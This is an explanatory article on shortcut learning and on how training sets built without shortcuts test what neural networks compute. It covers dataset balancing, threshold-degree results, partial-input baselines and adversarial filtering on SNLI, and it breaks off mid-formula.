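# Training datasets without shortcuts as tests of what neural networks compute

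## What a shortcut is and how a training set can test for one

Neural networks learn from examples, and many rules fit any finite set of examples. A network can therefore score well on a task by following a rule that nobody wanted it to learn. One way to investigate this is to build a training set in which the unwanted rule no longer works, train a network on it, and see what it does.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind of training, the network receives inputs paired with labels (the right answers), and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the weights to move the outputs closer to the labels. The training distribution is the process that decides which examples the network sees and how often. It includes everything that shaped the data, such as where the photographers stood or which phrases the annotators liked.

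Researchers usually run a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training and score the network on them afterwards. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but the held-out examples come from the same process and share all the same quirks. In an out-of-distribution test, researchers deliberately draw the examples differently to remove some of those quirks.

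Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, generated 4,000 images, each showing a star or a moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network (one in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next) reached 100% accuracy in training and did well on new images made the same way. When the researchers placed stars and moons anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned a rule about location.

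Location was a shortcut, a feature or procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution but fails when that distribution changes. Shape was the intended rule, the function that the task's designers want the network to learn and that gives the right answer on every valid input. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, by some of the same researchers, says that location and shape are both valid solutions to the training set of 4,000 images, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one that people prefer.

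The word "intended" matters in that definition because the same feature can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is irrelevant if the task is to classify the bird, so its correlation with the label is spurious, but if the task is to classify the habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. They define a spurious correlation as any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target, and a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

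A dataset can contain a shortcut that a given network ignores. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same stars and moons. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position, and this one averaged the results over the whole image, which left it little chance to use location. It scored 100% on both tests, but it could have done so without using shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A network that only counted white pixels would also have passed, and only a further test with randomised sizes would detect this.

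The same ambiguity turns up in current benchmarks. VSI-Bench consists of questions about the objects and rooms in videos. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from the benchmark's own templates, and its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. When they withheld the video, the score rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, partly because of regularities in the answers. For example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Someone who saw only the first result could easily have taken it as progress in spatial reasoning.

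### The experiment step by step

Write $r(x)$ for the answer that the intended rule gives on input $x$, and $s(x)$ for the answer that the shortcut gives. If $r(x) = s(x)$ on every example that the training distribution produces, a network that computes $r$ and a network that computes $s$ get identical scores in training and on any held-out test. Collecting more examples of the same kind changes nothing. Researchers have to break the tie themselves:

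1. State two hypotheses about what the network computes that agree on ordinary data. For the stars and moons: it goes by shape, or it goes by location.
2. Find the feature on which the hypotheses differ. Here that is location.
3. Rebuild the training set so that this feature no longer gives the answer away, for instance by letting both shapes appear anywhere.
4. Train a fresh network on the rebuilt set and change nothing else.
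5. Test it on inputs where the hypotheses give different answers, such as a star in the top left.

(Geirhos and colleagues trained only on the original images, so steps 3 and 4 extend their example.)

In *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) list three requirements for a dataset on which success reveals a particular property of a network. Each input must have exactly one correct label. The input must contain enough information to work out that label. The network must be able to work it out only if it has the property. They argue that natural images cannot meet the second and third requirements, because real scenes are ambiguous and full of statistical cues that compensate for whatever the network lacks. Their dataset for depth estimation consists of overlapping coloured rectangles, and the network has to work out which rectangle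 lies on top of which. No small patch of the image goes with a fixed depth, so the network has to combine evidence from distant parts of the image.

Changing nothing else in step 4 leaves the data as the only possible cause of a difference. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses the same approach to study how the difficulty of the data shapes the learning curve. It varies the mix of easy and hard examples while keeping the task, model, optimiser and training procedure fixed. Removing examples also makes a dataset smaller, which can affect the result on its own. Brown and colleagues controlled for this when they cut the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to answer without the video. For the model with the extra training, the gap between its scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the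 gap at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from the choice of questions. The same control works for a training set, although they used it on a test set.

### Why changing the test set is not enough

Changing the test takes much less work than retraining the network, and a changed test is often all that researchers have. It shows what the existing network learned from its training data, while retraining shows what a network of the same kind can learn from other data.

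Courtois and colleagues did both with their rectangles. They first showed an image to two leading depth-estimation networks that had learned from natural images, without retraining them. The results were poor, and the depth maps tended to be brighter towards the bottom, which makes no sense for randomly placed rectangles. This is evidence of what those networks had learned from natural images, but it doesn't show whether they could have learned to order rectangles. To test whether an architecture could learn this, the researchers trained a U-Net, a common design for image tasks, on the rectangles themselves. It still could not handle rectangles that hid parts of one another, even though its architecture gave it access to the entire image. Adding layers that pass information across the whole image helped.

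*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) tests whether a model fails a challenge test because of its training data or because of a weakness in the model itself. Liu, Schwartz and Smith took trained models and trained them further on a small number of the challenge examples. Their main task was natural language inference, which is classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One challenge set added "and true is true" to sentences, and another added "and false is not true". On both, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one model's ordinary score and its challenge score. The model was able to handle such sentences, but its original training data had lacked them. On a set with spelling errors, the further training barely helped.

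A third result shows that a challenge set can contain shortcuts too. Training on 100 examples from a challenge set about numerical reasoning closed the gap entirely, but the model got worse at its original task. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored above 80% on that set. For example, most sentences containing "more than" or "less than" had the same label. The model had probably learned a new shortcut from data meant to test arithmetic.

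A network may be able to learn one feature but rely on another when the training data allow either. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested for this in versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. In the ambiguous condition, a grammatical feature and a superficial one always occurred together in the training sentences. For example, every sentence labelled 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". The test sentences then had one feature without the other. In a control condition, the training labels followed only one feature. Models pretrained on little text could learn the grammatical features in the control condition, but they followed the superficial ones in the ambiguous condition. Only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words favoured the grammatical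 features with some regularity. Without the control condition, one might have concluded that the models with less pretraining had learned no grammar.

### Four ways to disarm a shortcut

Designers of training sets have roughly four options, and many datasets combine them.

- Balance it, by choosing examples so that the feature no longer predicts the label. With equal numbers of stars and moons in each quarter of the canvas, location is worthless as a clue. (Combinations of balanced features can still be predictive, which limits what balancing can guarantee.)
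- Filter it out, by deleting every example that contains a given pattern. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, sketch an experiment that removes all sentences with triply nested clauses and then tests whether a model still notices a wrong verb ending in one. The model cannot be leaning on remembered instances of the pattern.
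- Randomise it, by drawing the feature afresh for each example. In another dataset by Courtois and colleagues, a network has to spread a code to every pixel of a matching colour, and each input has new random colours and codes. What the network memorises about a colour in one input is useless in the next.
- Make it costly, by including cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Warstadt and colleagues did this when they replaced between 0.1% and 1% of their ambiguous sentences with ones that contradicted the superficial feature.

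*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses a more extreme version of the last option. Gray trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on a rule with eight possible input patterns and withheld the answer for one of them. Changing any single bit of an input flips the correct answer, so guessing from the most similar known pattern is always wrong. The wrong guess also causes errors in later predictions, which are scored during training. Some networks still recovered the missing answer.

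### Capacity and attribution

Gray's result supports a capacity claim, which is that a kind of network *can* learn a given computation from suitable data. Gray presents the result as an existence proof and leaves open when large language models do anything similar. An attribution claim is that a particular trained network actually uses a given computation. "The fully connected network sorted stars from moons by location" is an attribution claim, and the evidence for it came from testing that network.

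Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) draws this distinction and points to interventions as the more direct test. In an intervention, researchers change the internal variable and check whether the output changes with it.

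The table sets out what each result supports when the two rules disagree on the test inputs.

| Training data | Answers on the test | What this supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut intact | Those of the shortcut | Attribution: this network relies on the shortcut | Whether such a network could learn the intended rule |
| Shortcut intact | Those of the intended rule | This network does not depend on that shortcut | Whether it uses a different shortcut |
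| Shortcut disarmed | Those of the intended rule | Capacity: such a network can do without that shortcut | Whether an unnoticed shortcut remains, and what networks trained on other data do |
| Shortcut disarmed | Often wrong | Very little without further checks | Whether to blame the architecture, the optimisation, the amount of data or the artificial setup |

A network sometimes fails in the bottom row because the training data do not determine the rule, so failure there does not prove that the network cannot learn it. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, illustrate this with eight logical formulas, each built from "if … then" and an optional "not". Four of them are enough for training, provided that they cover all four combinations of true and false for "if … then", and both truth values for the "not" position, with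 and without the "not". A learner that works out the answer piece by piece can then solve the other four. If one of the training formulas is removed, the training set lacks one of the combinations for "if … then". The learner would have to guess, and its failure would not be evidence about its abilities. Geiger and colleagues call a training set fair when it passes this sort of check, and they found that standard networks failed on much larger fair datasets too. That makes inability to learn the rule a more plausible explanation, though still not the only one.

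A network can also fail because of optimisation, when training doesn't find the rule even though the data contain the information and the architecture can represent it. In Gray's experiment, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing answer after 50 passes through the training data. When Gray took the patterns that had failed and trained for 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A researcher who had stopped at 50 passes with a handful of runs could well have reported that transformers cannot recover the missing answer.

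It helps to check that a network can learn a task without a shortcut before adding one. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a network that has to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers first confirmed that it reached at least 95% accuracy on clean images within 12,000 training steps. They then added a perfect shortcut, trained new copies for up to the same number of steps, and tested them with the shortcut removed. If a copy fails that test, an inability to learn the digits is not a plausible explanation.

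Warstadt and Bowman, who are interested in how children learn language, give a general reason for trusting a model's success more than its failure. If a model learns a piece of grammar without some supposed advantage, that advantage was not necessary for that model. If it fails, it may have lacked something else, such as the sights and sounds that accompany speech to a child. Researchers can add what was missing and try again, but they can rarely be sure they have added everything.

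Warstadt and Bowman also note that a success can show that a learner does not need something, but not that the learner lacks it. A child could be born with knowledge that it could also have learned. Likewise, if a fully connected network trained on scattered stars and moons learned to tell them apart by shape, that would show that such networks can learn to use shape. But the network that scored 51.0% would still have its old weights and would still be going by location.

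## What balancing a dataset guarantees in theory

Balancing is easy for the stars and moons because the designer knows that location is the shortcut. It is harder for a collection of sentences, which contains tens of thousands of different words, because nobody knows in advance which of them are clues.

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues respond by treating every word as a suspect. They describe an input as a list of yes-or-no features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, where $x_i = 1$ might mean that the $i$-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the text. The label $y$ is 0 or 1. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature shifts the probability of the label:

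$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

(With three labels, each would have probability 1/3.) Film reviews break this condition because most reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation helps a program that only has to sort reviews. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in negations and sarcasm, and wouldn't decide on that word alone. They argue that if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how words combine, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

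### Testing a feature for bias

Even in a fair dataset, a word will rarely appear with each label exactly half the time. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences have label 1. If the true probability is 0.5, then $\hat p$ has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The test measures how many standard deviations $\hat p$ lies above one half, and flags the word if the result exceeds a cut-off $z^*$. That is the same as flagging it when

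$$\hat p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z^*}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a single word and a 1% risk of a false alarm, $z^*$ is about 2.33. A word seen 100 times then needs a share above 61.6% to be flagged, while one seen 10,000 times needs only 51.2%. But with a vocabulary of 28,000 words, a 1% risk for each would produce around 280 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of words. This raises $z^*$ to about 4.96 and the two thresholds to 74.8% and 52.5%.

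Gardner and colleagues ran the corrected test on SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. The test flagged many words, including very ordinary ones. "For" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link with the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest link with entailment.

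To test whether a network had picked up these links, they fed single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to that label against the 50 with the weakest. The model gave the label a probability between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for the first group. They point out that single words are very unnatural inputs, so this may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

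A significance test also flags tiny deviations when the dataset is large. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a current method that addresses this problem by also requiring a minimum effect size. The method covers any text pattern that a program can mark as present or absent. It splits the data in two, and a pattern found in one part must be confirmed in the other.

### Why biased collection breaks the condition

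People who write or select examples have habits, and Gardner and colleagues model a habit as rejection. An annotator draws an example from a fair distribution. If it contains a certain word and has label 0, the annotator throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples with that word, a fraction $1 - r$ of those with label 0 survive, and all of those with label 1 do. The share with label 1 becomes

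$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 52.6%, while the test's threshold falls towards 50%. The expected share exceeds the corrected threshold once the word has occurred about 8,900 times. A larger dataset is therefore more likely to fail the test even though it is no more biased. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they share a habit, for instance because they read the same instructions.

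Gardner and colleagues prove that if people edit examples from a biased dataset and relabel them, the edited examples also satisfy the condition, provided the edits change the label half the time for each feature. The only other ways to meet the condition are to start with unbiased data or to flip every feature every time. The proof assumes that features change independently of one another. Gardner and colleagues say no human editor will achieve this, so they treat the result as a guideline.

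### Two balanced features can add up to a shortcut

Gardner and colleagues admit that it is somewhat arbitrary what counts as a simple feature. The choice matters a great deal, as the stars and moons show. Suppose that each permitted quarter of the canvas holds the same number of images, and split location into two features:

| Vertical position | Horizontal position | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| top | right | star |
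| bottom | left | star |
| top | left | moon |
| bottom | right | moon |

In the dataset Geirhos and colleagues used, stars make up half of the shapes at the top of the image, and likewise at the bottom, on the left and on the right. Neither vertical nor horizontal position alone helps predict the shape, so the dataset passes the balance test for both features. But the two together always identify the shape, and the fully connected network trained on this dataset learned to classify shapes by location.

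The same thing can happen with words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label. A model can still label all four correctly by memorising pairs of words, but it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. They conclude that removing all shortcuts would require balancing pairs of words as well, and by the same reasoning triples and longer combinations.

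### Does balancing everything remove the task?

Schwartz and Stanovsky see a dilemma here, because balancing combinations of features can also remove the intended rule. Suppose the task is to report whether two bits differ. The four possible inputs and their labels have the same pattern as the table of stars and moons, but now the intended rule is the combination of the two features. To balance the pairs, they add four rows that repeat the original inputs with an extra symbol in front and the opposite labels. Every pair of bits then appears with both labels, and they say that no model could learn the original function from the eight rows. In language, if the longest document has $n$ words, a combination of $n$ words can be a whole document, so balancing all combinations of up to $n$ words leaves nothing to learn.

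They are right about that last step. If the same document has label 0 half the time and label 1 half the time, its label is a coin flip. But if the extra symbol counts as a third bit, the label in their eight rows is 1 exactly when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Balancing the pairs therefore moved the signal to the triples instead of removing it. This rule is called parity, and it is the kind of rule that Gray's transformers had to complete.

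When a known rule generates the labels, every complete input has exactly one right answer, so designers can balance the labels only with respect to parts of the input. Parity is the best case because it allows the largest parts. If all inputs of $n$ bits are equally likely, the label is still 50/50 given any $n - 1$ of the bits, and only the full set of $n$ determines it.

For other rules, the answer comes from a theorem by O'Donnell and Servedio, which Sun and Villagra (2013) restate in *Exponential Quantum-Classical Gaps in Multiparty Nondeterministic Communication Complexity*. Write each feature and the label as +1 or −1, and consider products of features. (The product of two features is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ.) For any rule and any chosen set of products, exactly one of these statements is true:

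- Some weighted sum of the products has the same sign as the label on every input.
- There is a distribution of inputs under which the label has zero correlation with every one of the products.

If the label is uncorrelated with a constant and with every product of up to $k$ features, then knowing any $k$ features leaves the label at 50/50. Combinations of size $k$ are then balanced. The threshold degree of a rule is the smallest $k$ at which the sign of some weighted sum of these products always gives the label. A designer can therefore balance all combinations smaller than the threshold degree, but no choice of examples will balance all the combinations of that size.

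For some simple rules, even individual features can't be balanced. Suppose the label is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Every example without the first feature has the label 0, so balancing that feature would mean leaving out all of those examples. The same goes for the second feature. The remaining examples would all have both features and the label 1, so the dataset still wouldn't be balanced.

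Most rules are not like this. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that nearly all rules on $n$ yes-or-no features have a threshold degree of $n/2$, or one of the two nearest whole numbers if $n$ is odd. For a typical rule on 100 features, a designer could balance every combination of up to 49. So the "sweet spot" that Schwartz and Stanovsky ask about, with enough signal left but no simple clues, exists for many rules. But experimenters don't pick rules at random, and one who wants an easily understood rule may well pick one of the exceptions.

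The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the balanced distribution covers every input. Some inputs may have zero probability, in which case they would never appear in the training data.

Balancing a dataset can also make its rule harder to learn. Gollakota, Karmalkar and Klivans (2020), in *The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning*, study learners that receive no individual examples, only estimates of how strongly the label correlates with functions they choose. Starting from a rule and a distribution that balances all combinations of fewer than $d$ features, they construct a family of related problems. The minimum number of queries such a learner needs grows in proportion to $2^d$, so it doubles each time $d$ increases by one. Neural networks train on individual examples, so this bound does not directly apply to them. It is still a reason to interpret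 a network's failure on a heavily balanced dataset with care, because the balancing may have made the rule much harder to find.

A designer who knows which features the rule uses can often avoid this dilemma by varying the others at random, independently of the rule's own features. No combination of the random features will then predict the label, and the relevant features stay as informative as before. This would work for the position of a star or a moon. It doesn't work for a clue that depends on the relevant features, such as the number of facts in a logic puzzle, and balancing several such clues at once can require a lot of computation. The dilemma is also harder to avoid in natural language, which doesn't come with a list of irrelevant features.

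Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable, because readers constantly rely on defaults. Someone who asks who the president of the U.S. is, without further context, normally means the current one, and a model with no such defaults would be bad at ordinary language. This is a good objection to balancing as a way to build useful models, but it matters less for an experiment that trains a network only to find out what networks can learn.

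### Uninformative is not the same as irrelevant

The competency condition treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this conflates two requirements. The first is that a feature should be uninformative about the label. The second, called counterfactual invariance, is that changing only the feature should not change the label.

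Eisenstein's toy reviews have three parts: a food, a verb such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. Suppose that 75% of the pizza reviews are positive and 75% of the sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label of a review. Now suppose that the following four endings are equally common for both foods:

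| Ending | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| is delicious | positive |
| isn't disappointing | positive |
| is disappointing | negative |
| isn't delicious | negative |

After balancing, no single word on its own gives information about the label. But changing "isn't" to "is" still reverses the label every time, and so does swapping the adjective. Checking only whether individual words are informative would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them matter.

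Designers can make a feature uninformative by choosing examples, but they cannot make the label invariant to it this way, because whether the label should change with the feature depends on the task. Eisenstein therefore recommends concentrating on features that are informative even though changing them shouldn't change the label, such as "pizza". Those correlations are the most likely to stop holding, since reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Making every word uninformative is nearly impossible in natural data. Even in the toy reviews, sentiment must be independent of the food and negation must occur exactly half the time with each sentiment, and a larger grammar adds more such conditions.

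*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses harder cases, in which the label really does depend on a feature but relying on it too heavily misleads a model. "Isn't" is arguably such a feature, since a model should be sensitive to it, but only in combination with other words. The paper argues that these features are more common in language tasks than pure coincidences like the one with pizza, and that neither requirement fits them.

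### Clues that survive balancing

Even when designers balance the right feature, networks can rely on another clue instead. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large, and replaced the top of each image with coloured noise. When the colour mostly went with the label in training, the networks scored 71.7% on a test where it did not, and only 38.0% on the worst combination of colour and label. Balancing the colour against the label raised these scores to 88.0% and 83.6%.

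They then added a green cross, whose position was also related to the label, and again balanced only the colour of the noise. Accuracy was 64.7% overall and 55.5% for the worst group. In another version, they balanced a hidden factor against the label, but made the noise one colour if either the factor or the label was 1, and the other colour if both were 0. The second colour then always meant label 0, so the colour helped predict the label even though the hidden factor did not. The networks scored 67.2% overall and 0% for the worst group.

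Schrouff and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the best possible predictor on data balanced for a factor will do equally well however that factor correlates with the label in later data. First, apart from the intended features, everything in the input must be connected to the label only through the factor. Second, the intended features must be independent of the factor among examples with the same label. This second condition often fails when the input determines the label, as when people read a review and rate how helpful it is. Selecting examples by label and factor together can then create a new link between the factor and the intended features. The guarantee does not cover a network that training has left short of the best possible predictor.

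A clue can also cancel out over the whole dataset while remaining predictive within each part of it. Phua (2026) constructs clues of this kind in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, which describes a network that reads a small table of examples and proposes a logical rule to explain the labels. Each training table contains three irrelevant features and has two halves, called environments. The probability that an irrelevant feature equals 1 depends on the label and the environment:

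| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second environment | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the two labels are equally common, someone who knows the environment can guess the label from the feature with 70% accuracy, but the feature is no help to someone who doesn't. This is the table of stars and moons with some noise added and the environment as the second feature. In a real dataset, the two environments might be two hospitals, and anything in the input that reveals the hospital would make the feature useful for predicting the label again.

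Phua shuffles the examples to hide which of the two environments each came from, and says that the network must learn to notice features that work in one environment and fail in the other. It is hard to see how it could, because after shuffling, each example's environment is effectively random and the three features carry no information about the label, even in combination. In tests, the trained network stayed above 92% accuracy with up to 32 irrelevant features, including ones strongly correlated with the label. But Phua does not report a comparison with a network trained without the two environments, so the environments may not be the reason for this accuracy.

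### Hiding part of the input

Checking features one by one requires a list of features. A partial-input baseline does not, because the network learns which clues predict the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how researchers choose a part of the input that should not be enough to answer, delete everything else from the training and test examples, and train and test a new model on what remains. Brown and colleagues did this when they withheld the video from VSI-Bench. In natural language inference, researchers usually delete the premise. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so a score above chance means that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels.

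Such a score doesn't identify the clue, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes. It also doesn't show that a model with access to the full input uses the clue, a point that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats. To find that out, researchers have to test that model on examples where the clue is missing or misleading. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes one such test, which changes part of the input and checks whether the model's answer changes.

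A score at chance does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues showed with two artificial datasets. In the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model given the full input can get the label from the premise alone.

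Training a second baseline on the premises alone would expose that trick, so their other dataset defeats both baselines. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and one in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
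| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so neither half of the input predicts the label on its own. But the two code words together determine the label, which means a model can score 100% without using the sentences.

Feng and colleagues also found this problem in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%, which means the model now solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. For example, it learned to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis described a crying boy and the noun was "camera", apparently because the children with cameras in similar training examples were smiling or happy. Neither the hypothesis nor the noun alone predicts this answer. One could test for this combination too, but there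 are too many possible combinations to test them all.

### What examples cannot determine

All these methods adjust the training examples, which constrain a network's outputs only on the inputs they cover. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion possible inputs. A training set of a million different inputs covers less than 0.1% of them, and a network can fit it perfectly while giving any answers on the rest.

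A network's answers on inputs outside the training set depend on the network and the training algorithm. Gardner and colleagues point out that a random sample of inputs will contain almost no pairs that differ in a single feature, so it shows little about how often changing one feature changes the label. If training favours functions whose output rarely changes when one feature does, the network will tend to learn such a function. That function will be wrong if the intended rule is something like parity, where changing any one feature changes the label. Adding pairs that differ in a single feature to the training set rules out some of the wrong functions.

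Even training and testing a network on every possible input would not show which procedure it uses. A network could compute the parity of ten bits by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd, by going through the bits in order and reversing a running answer at every 1, or by storing all 1,024 answers and looking them up. These procedures give the same output on every input, so researchers have to look at the network's internal workings to find out which one it uses.

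## Real text and image collections edited to weaken shortcuts

Researchers who use real sentences or photographs cannot choose the rule that determines the labels, as they can when they design a parity task. They usually edit an existing collection instead, by deleting, changing or adding examples, and then train a network on the result.

Much of this work uses natural language inference. In SNLI, the premises are photograph captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on SNLI and measured 89.4% accuracy. The same model trained without the premises reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy without the premises depends on the model as well as the data. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues found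 in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) that the much larger RoBERTa reached 72.0% without them.

To find the clues, Román Jaimes ranked pairs of neighbouring words by the score

$$\log n(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)},$$

where $n(w,l)$ is the number of times the pair $w$ occurs with label $l$. The second factor is large when the pair makes the label much more likely than usual, and the first favours pairs that occur often. Using the count itself instead of its logarithm put "in the" at the top of the list for contradiction, even though only 42% of its occurrences have that label. With the logarithm, "nobody is" came first. Many of the top pairs seem to reflect habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses:

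| Words in the hypothesis | Label | Share with that label | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | contradiction | 100% | negating the caption |
| a human | entailment | 93% | replacing a specific noun with a general one |
| on vacation | neutral | 92% | adding a plausible detail that the caption doesn't confirm |

### Deleting the easiest examples

In adversarial filtering, researchers delete the examples whose labels a model can predict too easily. They don't need a list of clues, because they assume that the model will find them. The version that Le Bras and colleagues studied, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which describes a dataset of commonsense questions. Earlier versions retrained a large model in every round, while AFLite trains only small classifiers. For SNLI it works like this:

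1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the examples, and then discard that tenth.
2. Use this model to convert every remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier (which only weighs and adds up the numbers) on one part, and have it predict the labels of the rest.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
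5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they exceed a threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. Points of two classes lay in concentric rings, which no linear classifier can separate. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, which made the task easy for a linear classifier. After AFLite deleted many of these points, the linear classifier performed poorly again, while a nonlinear one could still do the task.

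On SNLI, they compared the filtered data with a random subset of the same size:

| | Full SNLI (550,000 training examples) | Random subset (92,000) | Filtered (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa without the premise | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The drop to 62.6% mostly shows that the test examples left after filtering are hard for RoBERTa. This is expected, because the test set went through the same filter as the training set, and that filter used RoBERTa's representations to choose which examples to keep.

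A better test of the retrained model uses examples from another source, such as HANS, a challenge set aimed at models that answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. For example, "the dog near the man slept" doesn't imply "the man slept". Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI less strictly, to 182,000 examples, and tested on three kinds of HANS sentences where the hypothesis does not follow. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% on the first kind, from 28.2% to 46.3% on the second and from 21.7% to 38.5% on the third. Training on a random subset of the same size gave only 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%. This is good evidence that filtering made the model rely less on repeated words, though two of the scores are still below the 50% expected from guessing. The gains were mostly small or absent on two other collections of challenge examples. On questions that require world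 knowledge, accuracy was higher with the random subset (56.4%) than with the filtered one (53.9%).

People also did about ten points worse on the filtered examples. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete examples that are simply easy. An example can be predictable because it contains a clue or because the inference is simple, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Wrong labels may also contribute to the drop, since classifiers will tend to predict a different label for those examples and the filter will then keep them.

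Deleting data can also hurt performance. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its images. Their strongest network scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photographs when trained on the filtered images, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset.

Researchers who prune datasets have recently tried to separate the difficulty of the shortcut from the difficulty of the task. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and show that a network learns the background first. A strange-looking waterbird photographed against water therefore counts as easy, while an ordinary waterbird on land counts as hard.

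They prove a version of this for an idealised network. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c,$$

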